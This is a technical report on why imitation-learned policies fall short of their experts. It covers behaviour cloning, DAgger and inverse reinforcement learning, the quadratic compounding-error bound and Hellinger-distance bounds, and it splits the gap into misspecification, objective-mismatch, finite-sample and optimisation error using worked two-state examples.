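# Why imitation-learned policies fall short of the expert: optimisation, finite-sample and misspecification error

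## Imitation learning and the gap between expert and learner

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a system (the learner) to do a task from demonstrations by a person or system that already does it well (the expert). Engineers use it when good behaviour is easy to describe in words but hard to capture in a hand-written score, according to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020), which lists driving, robot control, helicopter flight and game playing among the successes of imitation learning. But the trained learner usually does worse than the expert. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) attributes this shortfall to imperfect search, limited demonstrations and a learner that cannot represent what the expert does. Separating these causes requires a precise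 definition of the shortfall.

### States, actions and return

Suppose a car learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. At each decision, the state s consists of the car's position and speed, the bend ahead and the other traffic. The driver chooses an action a, here a steering angle and a pedal pressure. The state then changes, partly because of the action and partly by chance. A policy π gives each possible action a probability in each state, written π(a | s), and a deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. One drive is an episode, the number of decisions in it is the horizon H, and the record of its states and actions is a trajectory. This is a Markov decision process because the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

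A reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1 scores each decision, and every decision that keeps the car safely in its lane scores 1. The return J(π) is the total reward that policy π receives over an episode, averaged over randomness in the policy and on the road. A flawless driver on a 100-decision trip has a return of 100.

Value functions measure how much a single decision matters. Q^π(s, a) is the expected total reward from now to the end of the episode if the car takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. V^π(s) is the expected total reward if π also chooses the current action. The advantage is the difference, A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s). Suppose 40 decisions remain and the driver would earn a point at each, so V = 40. Steering into the ditch earns nothing from then on, so Q = 0 and the advantage is −40. Drifting slightly towards the line, with the driver correcting at the next decision,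 may have an advantage of about zero. A method that only counts departures from the driver's actions treats these two actions alike, because the driver would have taken neither.

Write π_E for the expert's policy and π̂ for the policy that training produces. The quantity to be explained is the gap

J(π_E) − J(π̂),

which the literature calls suboptimality or regret. What makes it awkward is that the learner never sees the reward. The recordings hold states and actions and no points, so nothing in them marks the ditch as a disaster and the small drift as harmless. The learner can only try to behave like the expert, and a guarantee on the gap has to hold for whatever reward function turns out to be the true one.

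### Three ways to imitate

Behaviour cloning treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes splitting recorded expert trajectories into separate pairs of a state and the expert's action there. The expert can be a person driving the car remotely, a scripted controller or a planning program. A neural network takes in a state and outputs a probability for each action, or a predicted value for a continuous quantity such as a steering angle. A loss function measures how badly that output fits the expert's action, and gradient descent reduces the average loss by adjusting the network's parameters on one small random batch of pairs at a time. The trained network is the policy. The method is offline, so the car never drives during training and the expert is not needed once the trajectories have been recorded.

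Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Training starts with behaviour cloning on the expert's own drives. The resulting policy then drives, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. Those labelled states join the old data, a new policy trains on all of it, and the cycle repeats. In early rounds, while the learner is still bad, the expert can make a random fraction of the driving decisions, and this fraction shrinks to zero. The output is the policy from the sequence that does best on validation. Unlike behaviour cloning, DAgger needs an expert who will label states the expert would never have reached, but under some conditions it can keep the gap between expert and learner from growing faster than linearly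 with the horizon.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the original recordings and a road or simulator where the learner can practise, but needs nothing more from the expert. It alternates between a reward update, which fits a function that scores the expert's behaviour above the learner's, and a policy update, which improves the learner by reinforcement learning (trial and error), using the fitted function in place of the missing reward. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues write the aim as a game, min over π of max over r of J(π_E, r) − J(π, r), which means finding the policy with the smallest shortfall under the reward function that makes its shortfall largest. In generative adversarial imitation learning, a well-known version that Santana works through, a classifier estimates the probability D that a given state and action came from the expert, and the learner's reward is −ln(1 − D). Raising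 D from 0.3 to 0.7 lifts the reward from about 0.36 to 1.20. The output is again a policy, but learning it requires a great deal of practice, which is slow in a simulator and possibly dangerous in a real car.

### Why small mistakes grow

Supervised learning assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Behaviour cloning breaks this assumption, because the learner trains on states that the expert's driving led to, but its return depends on the states its own driving leads to. This mismatch is called covariate shift. If the car steers slightly wide in a bend, it ends up nearer the verge than the expert ever was. The recordings contain little or nothing about that position, so the next action is more likely to be wrong too, and the car moves further from the states it trained on.

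Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned this into a bound that grows with the square of the horizon. Let the expert be deterministic, and let the learner choose a wrong action with probability ε at each state on the expert's path. Rajaraman and colleagues give a short informal version of the argument. The learner makes its first mistake at decision t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), since it must get t − 1 decisions right beforehand. Assume the worst, that after this mistake it is lost for good and earns nothing. It then forfeits the H − t + 1 points still available. Summing over all the moments at which the first mistake could fall gives

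Hε + (H − 1)ε(1 − ε) + … + ε(1 − ε)^(H−1) ≤ min{H, εH²}.

The H inside the minimum is a cap. With at most one point per decision there are only H points to lose.

For a learner that errs once in a thousand decisions, ε = 0.001, the numbers come out as follows.

| Horizon H | Loss if each mistake cost one point (εH) | First-mistake sum | Bound εH² | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 | 10 |
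| 30 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.9 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 | 100 |

Increasing the episode length from 10 decisions to 100 multiplies the bound by 100. As a share of the expert's return, the bound rises from 1 per cent to 3 and then 10, even though the learner remains 99.9 per cent accurate. The cap has no effect until H = 1/ε, here 1,000 decisions, where εH² equals the whole return. For short episodes, the exact sum is about half the bound because the first mistake falls, on average, near the middle of the episode.

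The quadratic bound assumes the worst case, in which the learner never recovers from a mistake. A car that can steer back into its lane loses far less. But a tighter proof could not remove the square in general, because some problems do produce quadratic growth. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example due to Kääriäinen, in which the learner receives the correct previous output as input during training but only its own previous output at test time. For ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, the expected number of wrong outputs is about 4.7, against 0.1 if mistakes did not spread. Ross and Bagnell also constructed a Markov decision process in which a policy with error rate ε incurs the full quadratic loss.

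Rajaraman and colleagues caution that although the second construction exhibits a bad policy with a small ε, behaviour cloning would not learn that policy. Given one expert trajectory, it performs as well as the expert on this example. The quadratic law therefore describes how much performance a policy can lose at a given error rate, but not how large an error rate remains after learning from a given set of demonstrations.

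### Log loss and two distances

The error rate ε counts wrong actions, but training usually minimises a smoother loss. For discrete actions the standard choice is log loss, −ln π(a | s), where a is the action the expert took. The loss is about 0.1 if the learner gave that action a probability of 0.9, 0.7 if it gave 0.5, 4.6 if it gave 0.01, and infinite if it gave zero. Log loss comes from maximum likelihood. The probability of all the expert's actions is the product of their separate probabilities, and taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The policy with the smallest total log loss is therefore the one that makes the recorded drives most probable.

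That fit concerns whole trajectories, so theorists also compare policies that way. A driving policy, for example, gives a probability distribution over possible drives. The total variation distance between two such distributions is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any one event, such as "the car leaves the road before the bridge". It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no drive in common. If the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and R, the two policies' expected returns differ by at most R times this distance.

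This gives the quadratic law again and shows where each factor of H comes from. A learner that errs with probability ε per decision departs from a deterministic expert at some point in the episode with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^H, which is at most εH. For ε = 0.001 and H = 100, this probability is 0.095. One factor of H comes from the number of decisions at which the learner can err, and the other comes from R, which equals H when every decision can earn a point. If the episode can earn only one point, at the end, as when a marker checks the final answer to a mathematics problem, R is 1 and the same learner loses at most 0.095.

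The Hellinger distance is less intuitive but fits log loss better. Its square, for two distributions P and Q, is the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all outcomes. If the expert always brakes at a red light and the learner brakes with probability 1 − ε, the squared distance for that decision is very nearly ε, and the distance is nearly √ε. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) use this form in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, where the square runs from 0 to 2. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) put a factor of one half in front in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, so the square runs from 0 to 1. The factor changes constants but not growth with the horizon.

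For a total reward between 0 and 1, Rohatgi and colleagues bound the gap by the Hellinger distance between the trajectory distributions. When the expert is deterministic, the bound improves to a constant times the squared distance. A squared distance of 0.0001 then guarantees a gap of that order, while the general bound guarantees only 0.01. Neither bound contains the horizon H explicitly, so the loss need not compound as in the classical argument if training can make the trajectory-level distance small without a penalty for length. Training can do this with log loss when the policy class contains the expert.

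### Language models as imitators

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) illustrates the training objective with the words "The quick brown fox", after which the model should give its highest probability to "jumps". Pre-training on a large corpus and later supervised fine-tuning on chosen examples both use this objective.

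Training a language model to predict the next token is behaviour cloning. The state is the prompt together with the text so far, the action is the next token, and the horizon is the number of tokens. The transition appends the chosen token to the text, so it is deterministic. The expert is whatever produced the training text, people for a web corpus or a larger teacher model for distillation. Summing −ln π(token | text so far) over the corpus gives exactly the log loss of behaviour cloning, and Rohatgi and colleagues set out this equivalence formally. Sriraman and colleagues call imitation the dominant paradigm for understanding how language models train.

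Covariate shift carries over as well. During training, the model predicts each token from text the expert wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including its mistakes. Language-model researchers call the resulting decline exposure bias or error amplification. Training also still ignores the consequences of errors. The default behaviour cloning in *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), for example, trains web-browsing agents on the teacher's full responses, including the reasoning, and gives tokens in the executed command no more weight than filler tokens.

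Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, measured the shift in a 4-billion-parameter model that learned software repair from a 30-billion-parameter teacher. They let the student work on 100 tasks and compared its token probabilities with the teacher's at the states it reached, using a divergence that is zero when the two agree. When the student was fine-tuned on the teacher's trajectories alone, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 with further training. They attribute the rise to covariate shift, since the teacher's trajectories do not cover the states the student reaches. That is plausible, though overfitting to a fixed set of trajectories could produce a similar curve. There was also little sign that performance suffered, as the fine-tuned student's success on a separate fixed set of 100 tasks peaked at 20 per cent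 and then slipped to 19, a difference of one task.

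## How the gap splits into parts

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues attribute the gap J(π_E) − J(π̂) to three errors. Optimisation error comes from imperfect search within the policy class Π, the set of policies the learner can express. Gradient descent may find a mediocre network when Π contains a better one. Finite-sample error comes from a limited number of demonstrations. Misspecification error arises when Π does not contain the expert's policy. For example, a car that cannot recognise a hand gesture at a junction cannot respond to it as a human driver would, however long it trains.

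They describe misspecification error as a function of the expert's policy and the policy class, and say that "it cannot be improved by a better algorithm or more computation". Much earlier theory left this error out by assuming that the expert is realizable, meaning that π_E lies in Π. The quoted claim holds if misspecification error means the shortfall of the best policy in Π, but fails if it means everything that goes wrong once the expert lies outside Π. These two meanings are easy to confuse until the split is written as a sum.

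### The older split in supervised learning

The same division exists in supervised learning, where a system learns to predict an output from an input. The risk R(f) of a predictor f is its average loss over the true distribution of cases. Let f* be the best predictor of any kind, f_F the best one in the family F that the engineer has chosen, and f_n the member of F with the smallest average loss on n training examples. Then

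R(f_n) − R(f*) = [R(f_n) − R(f_F)] + [R(f_F) − R(f*)].

The first bracket is the estimation error and the second is the approximation error. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, trace this split to the work of Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in the 1970s and point out that it holds for any loss. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) describes the usual trade-off, in which a small family has a large approximation error and underfits, while a large family has a large estimation error and overfits. With many candidates and few examples, some bad candidate will probably fit the examples well by luck.

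Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added a term for the search. Finding f_n exactly can take a great deal of computation, and the effort is partly wasted, since the average loss on the training examples only approximates the risk. Suppose the search stops at some f̃_n whose training loss is within a tolerance ρ of the minimum. The extra risk R(f̃_n) − R(f_n), averaged over possible training sets, is the optimisation error. They set out how each quantity typically moves:

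| Change | Approximation error | Estimation error | Optimisation error | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger family F | falls | rises | no fixed direction | rises |
| More examples n | same | falls | no fixed direction | rises |
| Looser tolerance ρ | same | same | rises | falls |

The best way to reduce the total error depends on whether examples or computing time runs out first. If examples run out first, the engineer can keep optimising until the optimisation error is negligible, which leaves only the trade-off between finite-sample and misspecification error. If computing time runs out first, optimising roughly on more examples can give a smaller total error than optimising carefully on fewer. A robot with fifty recorded demonstrations is limited by examples, while pre-training a language model on web text is usually closer to being limited by computing time.

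*Statistical Learning Theory* notes that statisticians also call estimation error the variance and approximation error the bias, but Brown and Ali show that the two pairs differ. Bias compares the best possible predictor with the average of the models that different training sets would produce, and that average need not belong to F. When Brown and Ali increased the depth of decision trees, the bias fell to zero after depth 6 while the approximation error stayed positive. So an engineer who trains many copies of a policy and finds no systematic error in their average cannot conclude that the class contains the expert.

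### Four steps from expert to learner

Imitation departs from the supervised template in two respects. The benchmark is the expert, who may not be the best possible policy. And the quantity that training minimises, such as log loss on the expert's states, is a different thing from the return that the learner's own behaviour earns. In the formulas above a single loss does both jobs. Imitation therefore needs one more reference point between expert and learner:

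- π°, the best-in-class policy, is the member of Π with the highest return.
- π_∞ is the member that the training objective prefers given unlimited demonstrations.
- π_n is the member that it prefers given the n demonstrations actually available.
- π̂ is the policy that the search returns.

Adding and subtracting the return of each intermediate policy gives

J(π_E) − J(π̂)
= [J(π_E) − J(π°)]  (misspecification error)
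+ [J(π°) − J(π_∞)]  (objective mismatch)
+ [J(π_∞) − J(π_n)]  (finite-sample error)
+ [J(π_n) − J(π̂)]  (optimisation error).

Each intermediate return is added once and subtracted once, so the four terms sum to the gap without any assumptions about the task. The four-term split is this report's own. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe three errors in words and do not list objective mismatch separately.

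The new term arises because behaviour cloning does not account for how much each mistake lowers the return. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write the simplest form of cloning as a search for the policy that disagrees with the fewest recorded expert actions, with every disagreement counted equally. This hardly matters if the class contains a deterministic expert, because some policy then matches every recorded action. But if every policy in the class must disagree with the expert somewhere, the one that disagrees least often may not have the highest return, because some mistakes lower the return more than others.

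With unlimited data and a realizable deterministic expert, π_∞ takes the expert's action in every state the expert visits, so it earns the same return. Objective mismatch is then zero, provided no policy in Π earns more than the expert. If the expert randomises, π_∞ can depend on the loss. For a goalkeeper who dives left 60 per cent of the time and right otherwise, always diving left minimises the expected number of disagreements, even if Π contains the 60–40 policy. The 60–40 policy minimises log loss, which is one reason to train with log loss.

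The claim that no algorithm can reduce misspecification error is correct for the first bracket, because an algorithm that must output a member of Π cannot beat π°. But an engineer who collects plenty of demonstrations and trains to convergence sees the first two brackets combined, and a different objective may well reduce the second.

A theorem of Espinosa-Dice and colleagues leaves room for this. Their algorithm STILE, short for Scheffé Tournament Imitation Learning, assumes a finite class and known dynamics. For each policy it compares the states and actions that the policy would produce with N recorded state–action pairs from the expert. It bounds the shortfall by

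(3 / (1 − γ)) · min over π in Π of ‖d^π − d^{π_E}‖₁ + a sampling term.

Here d^π is the distribution of states and actions under π, the double bars denote the sum of absolute differences, and 1/(1 − γ) acts as the horizon (about 100 decisions when the discount factor γ is 0.99). The sampling term shrinks like 1/√N, but the first term, which is zero when the expert is realizable, does not shrink as N grows.

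The factor 3 comes from applying the triangle inequality twice. Let d be the distance from the expert to the closest policy in the class. STILE compares policies with the expert using only tests that distinguish members of the class. On those tests, the policy it chooses is at least as close to the expert as the closest member is, so the two policies are at most 2d apart. The closest member is d from the expert, which brings the bound to 3d. One d is misspecification, and the other 2d allow for the selection of a worse member even with unlimited data. STILE is of theoretical interest only, since it compares every pair of policies. A class of 1,000 policies has 499,500 pairs, and a neural network can express vastly more than 1,000 policies.

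The limit also applies only to algorithms confined to the class. Rohatgi and colleagues state this restriction when they call the smallest distance from the class to the expert irreducible. Brown and Ali give an example from regression in which leaving the class improves the fit. A regression stump splits the input range once and predicts one value on each side. Averaging two stumps that split at different points gives a function with three levels, which no single stump can express, and in their example the average fits the data better than any stump. Calling such averaging a better algorithm or a richer class is a choice of terms, but the accounts have to choose one.

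### An example with two states

Consider a task with one decision. The state is 1 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1. The expert sees the state, plays L in state 1 and R in state 2, and always earns 1. The learner cannot tell the states apart. Playing R in state 1 still earns 0.95, but playing L in state 2 earns 0.

The learner's class contains three policies. Always-L earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90. Always-R earns 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.955. W plays another action, which earns 0.50 in either state. Always-R is the best policy in the class, although it disagrees with the expert nine times out of ten.

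Cloning by majority picks always-L, since 90 per cent of the recorded actions are L. The gap is 0.10. Of this, 1 − 0.955 = 0.045 is misspecification error, which no member of the class can avoid, and 0.955 − 0.90 = 0.055 is objective mismatch. More demonstrations would not help, because the share of L in the recordings would only settle more firmly at 90 per cent. If the search gets stuck on W, optimisation error adds another 0.40. (With three policies nobody would get stuck; W stands in for a poor local minimum in a large network.)

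| Case | Policy returned | Misspecification | Objective mismatch | Finite-sample | Optimisation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited data, perfect search | always-L | 0.045 | 0.055 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Unlimited data, search stuck | W | 0.045 | 0.055 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| Five unusual demonstrations, perfect search | always-R | 0.045 | 0.055 | −0.055 | 0 | 0.045 |
| Five unusual demonstrations, search stuck | W | 0.045 | 0.055 | −0.055 | 0.455 | 0.500 |

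The unusual demonstrations are samples of five in which state 2 comes up at least three times. This has probability 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or about 0.86 per cent. In these samples, majority cloning picks always-R and earns more than it would with unlimited data, so the finite-sample error is negative.

The effect remains after averaging over samples. With one demonstration, cloning picks always-R 10 per cent of the time and earns 0.9055 on average. With three demonstrations the average is about 0.9015, with five about 0.9005, and in the limit 0.90. More data makes the learner slightly worse in this task because it finds the wrong policy more reliably. The effect is tiny here and is not a reason to collect fewer demonstrations, but it shows that the finite-sample term measures the distance to π_∞, which need not be a good policy.

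Optimisation error can be negative in the same way, if an inexact search happens to return always-R when always-L fits the data better. No policy in the class beats π°, so finite-sample and optimisation error together can at most cancel the objective mismatch, and the three terms never add up to less than zero.

Negative terms also appear in the supervised literature when the reference point changes. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) measures risk using a model's own predictions in place of the true distribution. The approximation term can then be negative, so the paper calls it a "gap" instead of an "error". The names in the four-term sum need the same caution, because each term is a difference between two returns. The loss attributed to the search also depends on which policy the data favour. For the same policy W, this loss is 0.400 when the data favour always-L and 0.455 when they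 favour always-R.

Enlarging the policy class helps only if the training objective leads the learner to a better policy. Otherwise, it can shift loss from misspecification error to objective mismatch. If the class contains only always-L and W, always-L is the best policy in the class, so misspecification error is 0.10 and objective mismatch is zero. Adding always-R lowers misspecification error to 0.045, but majority cloning still picks always-L, so objective mismatch rises to 0.055 and the learner's reward doesn't change.

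Cloning picks always-L, but the recordings contain no rewards, so no learner could know from them that always-R is better. The recordings would look identical if the rewards for the two mistakes were swapped, with R in state 1 earning nothing and L in state 2 earning 0.95. Always-L would then earn 0.995 and always-R 0.10, so a learner that guessed always-R would risk losing 0.90 to gain 0.055. The 0.055 loss here comes from missing information about the reward, and a better way of processing the same recordings cannot reliably recover it.

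### Choosing the yardstick

So far, π° has been the policy in the class with the highest true reward. This definition is natural when a simulator or a later test can score behaviour, but the learner cannot use the true reward during training. Two common substitutes are the worst case over a set of reward functions and a distance between the policy's and the expert's distributions over whole trajectories. Changing the measure can change π°, which changes how the same learner's gap splits into parts.

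Espinosa-Dice and colleagues define the best policy in Π for the worst case as the solution of a min–max game between policy and reward. The game's reward is chosen from a set of candidates called the reward class. For driving, they suggest, this class might include functions for staying near the centre of the lane and obeying the speed limit. Rohatgi and colleagues explain that the worst-case shortfall equals the total variation distance between the two trajectory distributions if the class allows every reward whose total over an episode lies between 0 and 1, and the state records the full history. A language model's context records the full history, and the one-decision task above meets this condition trivially.

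Suppose the learner also mixes its actions, playing L with some fixed probability and R otherwise. The squared Hellinger distance in the last column ranges from 0 to 2.

| Policy | Shortfall under the true reward | Worst-case shortfall | Squared Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always L | 0.100 | **0.100** | 0.200 |
| L with probability 0.988 | 0.099 | 0.110 | **0.189** |
| L with probability 0.9 | 0.095 | 0.180 | 0.229 |
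| Always R | **0.045** | 0.900 | 1.800 |
| W | 0.500 | 1.000 | 2.000 |

The best policy in each column is in bold, and it differs between columns. Always-L is the best policy in the class under the worst-case criterion, so its entire 0.10 gap is misspecification error. Under the true reward, 0.055 of the same gap is objective mismatch. Both accounts are valid: the worst-case account attributes to the class any part of the gap that the learner could not safely have avoided, while the true-reward account measures how much reward the class could have achieved with the right choice.

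Log loss rules out always-L, because that policy gives probability zero to an action the expert sometimes plays. With unlimited data, minimising log loss gives a policy that plays L with probability 0.9, which matches the recorded frequencies. But the member closest to the expert in Hellinger distance plays L with probability 0.988. The log-loss policy's squared distance from the expert is about 1.21 times the smallest possible, and Rohatgi and colleagues call a guaranteed bound on this factor the approximation ratio. Log loss and Hellinger distance both depend only on trajectories, so hidden rewards don't cause this mismatch. A different way of processing the same recordings can therefore remove it, at least in a case as small as this one.

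Taking the worst case over all rewards can greatly overstate a policy's shortfall. For always-R, it gives 0.90 when the true shortfall is 0.045. Prior knowledge can tighten the bound by narrowing the reward class. Suppose an engineer knows that playing R in state 1 loses at most 0.05, but knows nothing about the loss from playing L in state 2. The worst-case shortfall of always-R is then 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, while that of always-L is still 0.10, so always-R becomes the best choice. This requires only a bound on the loss from one mistake, not the full reward function. However, if the reward class leaves out the true reward, the bound may not hold for the true shortfall.

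Misspecification error depends on the environment as well as on the expert and the policy class. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) scores a deterministic policy by the probability that it departs from the expert at any point in an episode, and takes the larger of its scores in two environments. Suppose that in a second version of the two-state task, state 2 comes up 60 per cent of the time. Always-L then scores 0.6 instead of 0.1, but it is still the best of the three original policies, since always-R scores 0.9 and W scores 1. The best-in-class misspecification has risen sixfold although the expert's policy and Π are unchanged. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues likewise describe the misspecification term in the bound for their practical algorithm, GUITAR, as a property of the environment, the policy class and the reward class.

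### Splitting by reward instead of by policy

Theorists who study adversarial forms of inverse reinforcement learning usually divide the gap differently. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) considers K rounds of training, where round k has a learned reward r_k and a policy π_k. With r* for the true reward, it writes the average gap as

average of [(gap under r*) − (gap under r_k)] + average of [gap under r_k].

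*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) treats this split as standard and calls the two parts reward error and policy error. If the learner trails the expert by 0.10 under the true reward and by 0.02 under the learned one, the reward error is 0.08 and the policy error is 0.02.

The split suits these algorithms because each part matches one of their two updates, but the parts do not correspond one-to-one to the causes discussed above. The second paper divides the reward error further, into an optimisation error and an error in estimating values. In the co-pretraining paper's proof, limited demonstrations introduce error into the estimate of the expert's return under each candidate reward. The reward error can therefore include both imperfect search and finite-sample error. The policy error includes imperfect search, and also misspecification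 if no policy in Π can match the expert under r_k. An engineer cannot tell from a large reward error alone whether to collect more demonstrations or run the reward update for longer.

### When the expert is not the best policy

The gap measures the learner against the expert, which may be mediocre. Foster and colleagues state that their expert is an arbitrary policy, not necessarily an optimal one. All four terms are still well defined when the expert is suboptimal, but misspecification error can be negative because the class may contain a policy that earns more reward than the expert.

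If the rewards in state 1 of the two-state task change to 0.90 for L and 1 for R, and the expert still plays L there, the expert earns 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.91. Always-R earns 1 and always-L earns 0.81. The recordings are unchanged, so cloning still picks always-L and the gap is again 0.10. It now consists of a misspecification error of 0.91 − 1 = −0.09 and an objective mismatch of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The misspecification error is negative because a policy that ignores the state can beat the expert, but cloning cannot identify that policy from the recordings.

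If the learner can see the state, the expert becomes realizable. With unlimited data, cloning then reproduces the expert and the gap closes, but the learner earns 0.91 in a task where 1 is possible. The misspecification error is −0.09 and the objective mismatch is +0.09, so they cancel. When the expert is realizable, objective mismatch is therefore certain to vanish only if no policy in the class beats the expert.

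If the goal is the best possible return, the expert's own shortfall is a separate part of the gap, here 1 − 0.91 = 0.09. More demonstrations from the same expert cannot reduce it, because they repeat the same habit, and the learner needs some information about the reward to improve on that habit deliberately. The worst-case measure leaves this part out. If the reward class includes a constant reward, under which all policies earn the same, no policy can have a worst-case shortfall relative to the expert below zero. The expert's is exactly zero, so a realizable expert always counts as best in class, and a learner that outperforms the expert under the true reward cannot score better than the expert on this measure.

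## Error from limited or noisy demonstrations

If the policy class contains the expert and the search always finds the policy with the smallest log loss, any remaining gap to the expert is finite-sample error. The classical bound εH² doesn't specify how large the error rate ε is after n demonstrations, and substituting that value changes the bound considerably.

### Cloning as maximum likelihood

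The policy with the smallest log loss makes the recorded actions most probable. It also makes the complete trajectories most probable, because the chances of moving from one state to the next after a given action are the same for every policy. Foster and colleagues therefore treat each trajectory as a single sample and apply a standard result on maximum likelihood. If D² is the squared Hellinger distance (on the scale from 0 to 2) between the learner's trajectories and the expert's, then with probability at least 1 − δ

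D² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ) / n,

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The derivation is short:

1. Draw one trajectory from the expert and divide its probability under some other policy π by its probability under the expert. The average of the square root of this ratio is 1 − D²/2, by the definition of the Hellinger distance.
2. For n independent trajectories the averages multiply, giving (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nD²/2).
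3. Cloning can prefer π to the expert only if the ratio for the whole dataset is at least 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the average in step 2.
4. The chance that any policy at distance D or more does this is at most |Π| e^(−nD²/2). Setting this equal to δ and solving for D² gives the bound.

The horizon H does not appear anywhere in this derivation. For a class of a million policies and δ = 0.05, ln(|Π|/δ) is about 16.8, so 1,000 demonstrations give D² ≤ 0.034. When the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the loss of return is at most D, or about 0.18. With 4,000 demonstrations it is at most 0.09. The size of the class matters much less than the amount of data. With 1,000 demonstrations, going from a million policies to a trillion raises the bound only from 0.18 to 0.25.

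Neural networks have infinitely many parameter settings, so theorists replace |Π| with the number of policies needed to closely approximate every member of the class. For a simple linear policy with d parameters, Foster and colleagues get D² of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors. A bound of that form is useless for a network with a million weights and a few thousand demonstrations, so these results are better read as describing how the error scales than as predicting its size.

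### Why mistakes need not compound

If the expert is deterministic, Foster and colleagues prove a bound that shrinks faster:

J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ 4R · D²,

where R is the largest possible total reward. With R = 1 and the same million policies, this gives 0.13 for 1,000 demonstrations and 0.034 for 4,000. Four times the data now cuts the bound to a quarter instead of a half.

The proof avoids covariate shift by considering only the first disagreement between learner and expert. Until then, both take the same actions and so meet the same states with the same probabilities. The chance of a disagreement during an episode is therefore the same whether the expert or the learner is driving. After a disagreement, the proof assumes that the whole reward R is lost.

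When every policy in the class is deterministic, the counting is elementary. A policy that departs from the expert in a share p of episodes agrees with all n demonstrations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). Allowing for |Π| such policies, every policy that survives has p ≤ ln(|Π|/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 demonstrations that is 0.017, and the gap is at most 0.017R. (The theorem's 0.13 is larger because it also covers learners that randomise, and its constants are loose.)

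The older analysis gets its quadratic bound by multiplying two inequalities. The gap is at most RH times the error rate per decision, and the error rate is at most of order ln(|Π|/δ)/n. Foster and colleagues note that each inequality is tight on its own, but in different cases. With H = 100 and n = 1,000, a policy that errs independently with probability 0.001 at each decision departs from the expert in about 9.5 per cent of episodes. It is therefore inconsistent with about 95 of the demonstrations, and cloning rejects it. Cloning can select a policy with the same error rate only if its mistakes are concentrated in very few episodes, for instance if it errs at every decision on the one drive in a thousand that takes place in fog. That policy loses 100 points in one episode out of a thousand, an average loss of 0.1, whereas the quadratic formula gives a bound of 10.

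An expert that randomises is harder to copy than a deterministic one. Suppose an expert plays L half the time, earning 1 for L and 0 for the alternative. After 100 demonstrations, the recorded share of L is typically off by about 0.05, and so is the return of a learner that copies that share. Halving the error takes four times the data. Foster and colleagues' bound for randomising experts has a leading term of order σ√(ln(|Π|/δ)/n), where σ² measures how much the expert's own random choices affect the outcome. σ² is zero for a deterministic expert and never more than R². They also prove that no algorithm, even one that queries the expert, can improve on this dependence in general.

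Rajaraman and colleagues nevertheless found a rate of about 1/n for randomising experts when the states and actions are few enough to list in a table. This rate applies to the gap averaged over possible training sets. In the example with L, the average gap is exactly zero because the errors of learners that play L too often cancel the errors of those that play it too rarely, but any single trained learner is still off by about 0.05.

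### Where the horizon comes back

Foster and colleagues' bounds can depend on the horizon through R or through ln|Π|. If every decision can earn a point, R equals H, and the gap for a deterministic expert grows linearly with H but does not grow as a share of the available return. Some linear growth is unavoidable. For example, two candidate experts might differ only on a type of road that makes up one episode in n. The probability that n demonstrations contain no such road is about 0.37, and a learner that then guesses wrong can lose H points each time it meets one, which gives an average loss of order H/n.

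Episode length can also matter through the size of the policy class. A single network that controls the car at every step uses the same parameters throughout, so a longer drive need not require a larger class. But if the policy has a separate rule for each step, the class grows with the number of steps. For a table of 100 states and 4 actions, ln|Π| is about 139 if one rule serves the whole episode, and about 6,930 if each of 50 steps has its own.

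This assumption separates the new linear rate from the quadratic rate of Rajaraman and colleagues. They study tabular problems with |S| states, a separate rule for each step and a reward between 0 and 1 per decision. At each step, their cloned policy copies the expert in every state that appears in the demonstrations at that step, so it can err only in the other states. A state with probability p is missing from all n demonstrations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it adds at most p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected error rate, which is never much above 0.37/n. Adding over the states gives an error rate of at most order |S|/n, and the classical argument turns this into a gap of order |S|H²/n.

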